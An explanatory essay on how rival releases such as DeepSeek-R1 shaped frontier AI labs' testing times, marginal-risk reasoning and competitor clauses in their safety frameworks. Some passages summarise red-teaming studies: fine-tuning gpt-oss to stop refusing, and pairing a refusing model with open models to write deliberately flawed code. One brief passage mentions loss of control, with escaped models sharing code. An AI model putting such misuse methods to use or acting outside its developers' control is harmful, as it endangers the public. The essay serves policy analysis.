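TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes OpenAI's shorter tests particularly to competition from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. The Decoder and City AM, summarising the same Financial Times article, instead name Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. These American companies probably worried OpenAI more than DeepSeek did, because all three had large budgets and could sell to American businesses and government offices that would not send their data to China.

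The case that R1 led Google to rush Gemini 2.5 Pro is even weaker. In December 2022, about two years before R1, Google had already lowered a safety requirement to speed up releases. By March 2025 it was competing with OpenAI for first place on the main benchmarks, which would have been a reason to rush the model even without R1.

R1's effects are hard to separate from those of the change of US government, which came within the same week. The Trump administration withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI, and at a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety. Companies had made their promises about safety reports under Biden and now had less reason to fear the consequences of breaking them. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released that April, was about as short as Google's, which suggests a cause that affected the whole industry.

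New models had also become cheaper to make. Developers increasingly updated existing models without retraining them from scratch, and OpenAI revised its safety framework in April so that automated tests could keep up with these updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI released o3-mini, Deep Research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 within 11 weeks. Testing each for six months, one after another, would have taken two and a half years.

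A minor update may not need six months of testing. That argument is weaker for o3, the model whose testers complained to the Financial Times, because OpenAI itself presented o3 as a major advance.

R1 may have mattered most by changing how far ahead OpenAI thought it was. On the day o3-mini came out, a Reddit user asked Altman whether DeepSeek had changed his plans. Altman said that OpenAI would still produce better models but "will maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead is enough to make the strongest team take more risks. Altman's remark does not show that OpenAI tested any model less because its lead had shrunk.

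### OpenAI turns to open weights

When someone in the same Reddit session asked about releasing model weights, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority, according to the text Willison preserved.

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model, its first since GPT-2, within several months. He said OpenAI would evaluate it under its safety framework, like any other model, and "do extra work" because people would modify it after release (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

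R1's influence is clearer on this decision than on the testing times, because Altman first called for a new strategy 11 days after R1's release, while answering questions about DeepSeek. But there were other influences. People in the industry interviewed for *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) emphasised customers. OpenAI could not use a hosted model to serve a bank that wants to keep its data on its own computers, or a factory that wants AI in machines with no internet connection. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, didn't consider the plan a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI also wanted to take influence away from Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known open ones in the West.

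OpenAI then postponed the model twice. It had planned a release by the end of June, but that month Altman moved the date to later in the summer. He said the researchers had made unexpected progress and needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for this delay.

The next delay was for safety reasons. On 10 July, reports said that the model would come out the following week. Altman confirmed that this had been the plan, but said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and didn't know how long they would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning withdrawn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

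OpenAI published the weights on 5 August as gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, about three weeks after the release date it had abandoned. Before the release, it ran an experiment in which it fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says this experiment contributed to the decision to release.

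These postponements are evidence against the idea that developers abandon staged deployment once a rival releases open weights. By then, R1 had been available for almost six months, and other Chinese developers had also released open reasoning models. If OpenAI had thought further caution was pointless, it would have had little reason to announce an indefinite delay. The model may also have needed other work, but the fine-tuning experiment makes the safety explanation credible.

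OpenAI also had unusually little to lose by waiting. Downloads of gpt-oss are free, so a three-week delay lost it some publicity and goodwill but little revenue. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a last check was worth more than it would have been for a hosted model. In terms of the earlier decision rule, *c* was low and *b* was high. OpenAI could therefore sensibly delay gpt-oss and hurry o3, which it was selling in competition with Google's models.

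OpenAI was also careful about which model it released. In July reporters expected the open model to match o3-mini, which OpenAI had offered on its own servers for more than five months. OpenAI had therefore seen how the public used a model of roughly that ability before it published weights, though not how people would use the open model itself. It kept its strongest models closed. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said it also built gpt-oss only from publicly known components so that competitors couldn't learn its proprietary techniques (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

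### Whether R1 removed a stage

None of these releases is a clear case of a developer skipping a planned stage because of R1. Deep Research comes closest, but OpenAI limited access to it and tested it further before widening the release. Evidence that, before January, OpenAI had planned a longer trial for o3 or Deep Research would change this judgement.

R1 probably did make some releases faster, since Altman said it would and had no obvious reason to make it up. The size of the speedup is unknown, because o3-mini was released on schedule and the other four models had no publicly announced dates to compare against.

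The best-supported change is that developers published safety reports later and with less detail. Three of the five models in the table reached users without one. R1 was only partly responsible, because the longest delays came in March and April, when American competition, a new government and cheaper updates also contributed. R1's clearest effect on staging was that it helped persuade OpenAI to publish weights again, which added an irreversible stage that the company had avoided since GPT-2.

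## The argument that holding back no longer matters

Another company in OpenAI's position might have released gpt-oss without the extra safety tests, because people who wanted to do harm could already download capable open models. Its argument would run as follows:

1. A rival has released a comparable model.
2. People who want to cause harm can use the rival's model, and will.
3. A second release therefore adds little harm.
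4. Delay has real costs, such as lost sales and useful work that nobody gets done.
5. So the developer may drop the delay.

This argument has two gaps. The added harm is small only if all of it comes from deliberate misuse, but a model that gives dangerous medical advice also hurts people who never meant to misuse it. A delay can also be useful even if it doesn't keep a capability from attackers, since OpenAI was also using the time to learn about gpt-oss itself.

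Most research on this argument is about whether a developer may weaken its safeguards after a rival's release, not whether it may shorten a stage. The reasoning is similar, because both changes give more people a dangerous capability with less protection. But a developer can skip a stage and keep its other safeguards, which adds less harm than dropping the safeguards too.

### Where the argument comes from

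The idea of comparing a release with what people already have became prominent in research on open weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked about the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much they add to the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already make possible. An open model's accurate description of a dangerous pathogen, for example, is less alarming if the same description is on Wikipedia.

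They proposed six steps for anyone who studies a kind of misuse: identify the threat and who is behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, show how much risk open models add, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they checked seven earlier studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increased the risk, though their warnings could still be right.

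Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because someone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share that model with people who have no special skill. The same method gave different answers for the two harms, so it can't support a general claim that another release adds little risk.

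They also warned that their framework was not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. They mainly compared open models with closed ones and older tools, not one company's model with a competitor's. But a rival's model is part of what people already have, so their framework leads easily to the argument above. Several companies have since written versions of that argument into their safety frameworks.

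In November 2026, Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, and the safety organisation Concordia AI jointly published a version of this argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is a stricter condition than a rival having released a comparable model. The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. Z.ai would benefit from the lighter measures if "well below" includes a model that is some months behind.

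### What to compare a release with

Marginal risk depends on the baseline as much as on the model. Williams and colleagues list four baselines that AI developers could use: human performance on the same tasks, the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice of baseline to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline also includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen find that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommend that they do.

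Suppose the expected harm from some kind of attack is 10 units a year without modern AI. Either of two comparable models alone would raise it to 14, and both together would raise it to 14.5. Each model adds 4 units when measured against the pre-AI baseline of 10. If the rival has already released its model, the developer can use the post-AI baseline of 14 and report that its own model adds only 0.5.

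Now suppose neither company has released yet and each expects the other to release. Each calculates that its own release would add 0.5 units, so both release. Together they add 4.5 units, 3.5 of which neither company counted.

Other industries also compare risks, but usually not in this way. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which makes good current practice the minimum standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a closer parallel in virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, though those laboratories operate under strict government oversight.

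To judge whether another month's delay would prevent any attacks, a developer needs a baseline that includes the rival's model, because attackers can use it. Judging whether the total danger is acceptable, as a developer or government might want to do, requires a fixed baseline. An argument for dropping a delay can therefore be sound even when the total danger has become unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that a moving one may allow gradual "risk creep".

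### Whether attackers would use the rival's model

According to Williams and colleagues, one company's weaker protections leave misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

Attackers may not know that a suitable model exists, because companies don't always publish what their models can do in dangerous fields. Someone who tries only the most famous chatbot gains a lot if its developer drops its protections, even if a lesser-known model would help just as much. This matters less when the rival is as famous as DeepSeek became after releasing R1.

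Switching between two hosted chatbots is usually easy, but switching to an open-weight model takes more hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools, skilled developers with one server, professional teams that can fully fine-tune a model, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy, which ordinary users can download and run. Switching to an open model therefore tends to get easier in the months after its release.

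Developers often don't make clear which of these people they have in mind. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise two companies can disagree about whether a rival's model is comparable simply because they have different attackers in mind. Writing the description first also makes it harder to choose whichever attacker favours an early release.

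An invented example shows how much the number of people reached can matter. Suppose that 100 people would attempt an attack if they had a capable model without safeguards. Thirty of them know about the rival's model and can run it, and each has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is

30 × 0.02 = 0.6.

A second developer then releases a comparable model, also without safeguards. This one is better known and easier to use, so it reaches 50 more of the 100. The expected number rises to

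80 × 0.02 = 1.6.

The second release adds an expected 1.0 successful attacks, more than the rival's release did, even though the second model has no capabilities that the first lacked. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 45% to 80%.

In this example, the second developer could have prevented 1.6 attacks by holding back, but the rival's release reduces that number to 1.0. The share removed, *k* in the earlier decision rule, is 0.6/1.6, or 0.375. This is just below 0.4, the value at which the stage in the earlier example was no longer worth its cost of 6.

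Time and the developer's own safeguards both change the result. If a hosting company puts the rival's model on a cheap website and 75 of the 80 people can now use it, the second release adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. If the rival's model still reaches only 30 people, but the second developer's safeguards stop four in five of the other 50, the release adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. A developer that can't justify further delay may therefore still have good reason to keep its safeguards.

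### When two models do more harm together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether someone could get more harmful results from two models together than from either alone. One experiment paired each of 100 programming problems with three possible security flaws, for a total of 300 tasks. Each task was to write a program that worked but contained the given flaw.

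Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, almost always refused to write such a program. Weaker open models usually complied, but many of them couldn't write one that worked. Jones and colleagues therefore asked Claude for an ordinary, secure program and had an open model add the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result met both conditions. They also had each open model do the job alone, either in one step or in the same two steps. The table uses whichever of these worked better and gives success rates in per cent:

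| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 |

Claude alone succeeded on none of the tasks. Its refusals could not prevent misuse of the models in combination, because nobody had asked Claude for anything harmful. Pairs of models also did better than single models at producing explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

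If the argument for dropping a delay were right, we would expect nearly the opposite of these results. For someone who already had Llama 2 70B, access to Claude raised the success rate by about 39 percentage points, even with all of Claude's safeguards in place. A rival's weaker open model can therefore make a later release more dangerous than it would be alone. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model throughout its deployment, since any new release by another developer could create new risks.

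But Claude was much stronger than the open models in this experiment. A rival's model that can do both the difficult part and the harmful part would gain less from a partner, as the six-point gain for Mixtral suggests. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a rival that has nearly caught up, or that is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude also generated the problems, and GPT-4 did the judging instead of a security expert, although that is unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

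### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents happen to people who aren't looking for a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues mention bad health advice, harm to mental health and help with suicide attempts, all of which are likely to increase with the number of users.

Suppose that a rival's chatbot has 20 million users and causes one serious injury a year per million users, or 20 a year. A second chatbot with the same faults attracts 30 million users, 10 million of whom leave the rival's. Together they now have 40 million users and cause 40 injuries a year. The second release adds 20 injuries a year rather than 30, because the people who switched already faced the same risk. It would add close to none only if almost all its users came from the rival.

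For loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, the risks of separate models can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%,

or about twice the risk from one. A developer can't call its own 1% negligible just because a rival has already taken the same risk.

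The true total could stay near 1% if both companies use a training method with the same hidden flaw, because their models may then fail in the same circumstances. Williams and colleagues suggest that the total could also exceed 2%, because escaped models might exchange code and strategies, but this is much more speculative than the simple sum.

An additional developer adds little risk when disaster is already very likely. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that, with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter offers a counterexample in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. Two of them bring the total to 96%, and the third raises it only to 99.2%. This exception is valid, but a company could use it as an excuse only if it believed that disaster was already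 almost certain.

### How small increases add up

Even accurate comparisons can allow risk to grow if each new release becomes part of the next baseline. Suppose that risk starts at 100 and five releases in a row each add 10% to the level they find:

| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
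| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

If five releases each raise the risk by 10% over the previous level, the total reaches 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the starting level. After eight such releases, the risk would have more than doubled. If every company allowed itself to add up to 15% to the previous level, all five releases would go ahead. If they measured the 15% from the starting level instead, the second release would exceed the limit.

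Williams and colleagues also describe a faster decline, in which one company drops its safeguards and several others quickly follow to avoid losing customers. The least responsible developer then sets the standard for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise warns that measuring risk against competitors could let companies weaken standards collectively. The slower decline is harder to notice because every company can truthfully say that its own release changed little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that successive open-weight releases can have this effect.

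Better defences can offset the growth in risk if there is time to build them. If each release raises the risk by 10% and defences then cut it by 10%, every round multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it slowly falls. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider how much harm society can absorb at the time of a release, as well as what the model can do.

### The five asbestos mines

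Liability law has dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. None of the mines protects its workers. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have developed the cancer anyway, because exposure at the other four mines was enough to cause it.

If a court accepted this argument from every company, none would be responsible for an illness that the five of them had caused. This is because, under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" its conduct. Some jurisdictions therefore set the test aside when several parties contributed to the harm, and hold each company liable for failing to protect its workers.

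An AI company that drops a safeguard because a competitor has none would be making the mines' argument. It might also be in a worse position than a company that never had the safeguard, because it acknowledged the risk by adopting the safeguard and would struggle to claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

The analogy fits when people use several companies' models to make fake intimate images of one victim. It fits less well when an attacker uses only one model, because the other companies contributed nothing to that attack. Williams and colleagues treat liability as a real risk for companies but do not attempt a full legal analysis.

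### The case for the argument

For some kinds of misuse, releasing a model comparable to a rival's adds little harm. If nearly every capable attacker can already run the rival's model, withholding a similar one prevents very few attacks. Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 finding of low marginal risk for vulnerability searches is a reasonable precedent, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026 Zhang cited an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

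Delay and safeguards also have drawbacks for people outside the company. A filter that blocks attackers sometimes blocks honest security researchers too, and a model in limited release can't help most of the people who could use it. If the rival's product is less safe, waiting can even cause accidents. In the chatbot example above, suppose the second company's model causes only 0.2 injuries per million users and still attracts 30 million people, 10 million of them from the rival. The rival's remaining 10 million users suffer 10 injuries and the second company's users suffer 6, so the total falls from 20 to 16. This is a good reason to end a delay, but only for a company that has done enough testing to know its model is safer.

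The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows how to measure absolute risk well. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that advanced AI has no such history and may fail in new ways. A developer can still give two models the same test and see which is more capable, even if it doesn't know how likely an attack is.

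That comparison measures capability, however, and estimating harm from it takes most of the same guesswork. A model that scores five points higher on a biology test might enable no additional attacks or several. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and Zhang notes that marginal-risk comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. Marginal risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, but a developer still couldn't confidently tell a 2% increase from a 10% one.

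### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared the model with both a danger threshold of its own and the models others had released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the dangerous biological capabilities of open models. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

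Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

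They compared the result with three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful task into harmless parts.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and open models | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 |
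|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Clearly better | Worse |

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss was compared only with o3 and scored lower on every test. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training hardly helped, because gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live system, but a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could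 make them unobserved.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. A weakness in their method strengthens this conclusion, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open models. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models and probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

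The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods at OpenAI's request, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. A model slightly weaker than o3 was therefore not far from expert level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but it had not asked METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

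OpenAI's baseline also changed during the study. At first it compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The new releases had lowered gpt-oss's marginal risk without any change to gpt-oss itself. OpenAI was right to count them, since attackers could use them. But if each developer in turn counts the others' latest releases, risk can build up as in the five-release example.

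Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and urged developers of open models to consider absolute risk too, because risk could reach high or critical levels over a series of releases "even without any clear step change improvements". Zhang finds the same results more worrying than OpenAI does. On the test of practical knowledge, the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts, so gpt-oss added little partly because rival models were already so capable.

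OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had also concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below High, so OpenAI did not have to rely on its rivals' releases alone. If both gpt-oss and Kimi K2 had reached High, gpt-oss would have been too dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, yet it would have added little to what attackers could already download. Wallace and colleagues give no rule for that case.

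## Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some AI developers' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which make the developer's safeguards or delays depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's framework has one for models that are dangerous by the company's own standard but resemble a model a rival already has. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found such clauses, stated or implied, in at least six of the thirteen published frameworks.

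Competitor clauses come in three kinds. A permission clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has a similar model with weaker safeguards. A matching clause requires a developer to be as careful as its rivals, if they are careful. A lead clause requires a developer to hold back a dangerous model until it can show the model is safe, but only while no rival is close behind.

| Clause | When it applies | What it does | If a careless rival releases a comparable model | Example |
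|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | A rival has a dangerous capability and weaker safeguards | Allows weaker safeguards | The developer may loosen its own | OpenAI since April 2025 |
| Matching | All relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Requires safeguards at least as good, and delay until they are ready | The duty does not apply | Anthropic since February 2026 |
| Lead | No rival will soon have such a model | Requires delay until the risk is contained | The duty ends | Anthropic since February 2026 |

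A careless rival's release reduces the developer's obligations under permission, matching and lead clauses. When little is known about the rival, a permission clause keeps the safeguards in place until the developer has established that the rival is careless, whereas matching and lead clauses require nothing extra until the developer has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

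The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, released in April 2025, added a competitor clause that the 2023 version lacked. The framework covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens up new ones. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

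OpenAI normally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. If another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if it meets four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has done this.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
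3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is easy to meet when the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous biology requests and the rival's block 20%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 25% and still be more protective than the rival. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second condition, but the framework doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk or explain how OpenAI would measure one.

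The clause applies only to the capability area in question, so a rival's poor cyber safeguards would not let OpenAI weaken its biological ones. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers to a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework itself covers a rival that develops or releases one. A model that nobody outside the rival company can use could therefore count, although OpenAI would find it very hard to confirm anything about it.

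The clause in OpenAI's framework doesn't mention stages of deployment. But the framework lists limiting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so OpenAI could use the clause to end a vetted-partner stage early. The clause would be harder to apply to open-weight models, because users can strip the safeguards from both companies' models, which makes it difficult to show that one model is more protective than the other.

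A rival's release can affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. Before a deployment, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Among other things, it must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement. A rival's release could therefore contribute to a lenient decision without OpenAI announcing any adjustment, though the company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

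Rivals have less influence on whether OpenAI classifies a model as dangerous. For biology, the High threshold is based on how much the model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline stays the same no matter how many capable models other companies release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta's threshold depends on which models its competitors have released. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and treats the model as critical only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Read literally, the rule would exempt two equally dangerous models from different companies, because an attacker who lacked one could use the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

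Under its first safety framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what other tools already offer, including "currently available open-weights models". Under its own first framework, Amazon looks for a material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rivals' models. Neither framework commits the company to announcing when such a comparison has changed a decision, so outsiders would probably not notice.

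Google DeepMind's first safety framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. The second, in February 2025, allowed the company's adoption of its protocols to depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a condition that could have applied to almost everything in the document. Google DeepMind removed that condition in September 2025 but kept a narrower allowance for security against theft of model weights. It may adjust the security level if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

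This narrower version is easier to defend, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. But "publicly available" could also describe a model that people can only use through a website. In that case, someone who stole Google's weights could remove the safeguards, which the rival's customers could not do.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, adding a new set of capability levels to track. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the update an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little external accountability.

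### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only in consultation with governments. Its example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI itself could help to stop it.

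In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor or threaten imminent catastrophe. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk, and would press the US government to regulate. The clause stayed in a footnote through the May 2025 revision.

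OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added competitor clauses within three months of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025. But Anthropic had widened its own clause three months before the release, so companies were already preparing for careless rivals when R1 came out.

Anthropic previously described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language and separated the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

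The most important measure that Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally is protecting model weights against theft by hostile states, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic now recommends this measure for the industry. It kept its existing protections, known as ASL-3, which include filters against chemical and biological misuse and controls against theft by less capable attackers.

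Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do and all may end up worse off. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence how AI develops. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

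That makes the February change unusual. Anthropic gave up its old promise because it expected a rival's release, or something like it, to make the promise pointless. It did not claim that any particular release had already done so. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, still says that the situation has not arisen.

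### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation.

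Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The July revision specifies that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

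In the first scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can do so, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The second, a matching clause, applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then do at least as well overall, and delay until it does.

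The third, "general upleveling", applies to ordinary models too. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

The second scenario requires every competitor with such models to meet the standard, so it doesn't apply if even one falls short. If there are four such competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each of them, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

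### What happens when a careless rival catches up

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model in January and no competitor is close. Anthropic can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained, so under the first scenario it has to wait. In March, a rival with weak safeguards releases an equally capable model.

Anthropic no longer has a lead, so the first scenario no longer requires it to delay. The second scenario doesn't apply either, because one competitor is careless, even if all the others are careful. The third could still require Anthropic to copy a better safeguard from one of the careful companies, but not to hold back the model while it does so. Appendix A therefore no longer requires a delay, although Anthropic knows no more about its own model than it did in January.

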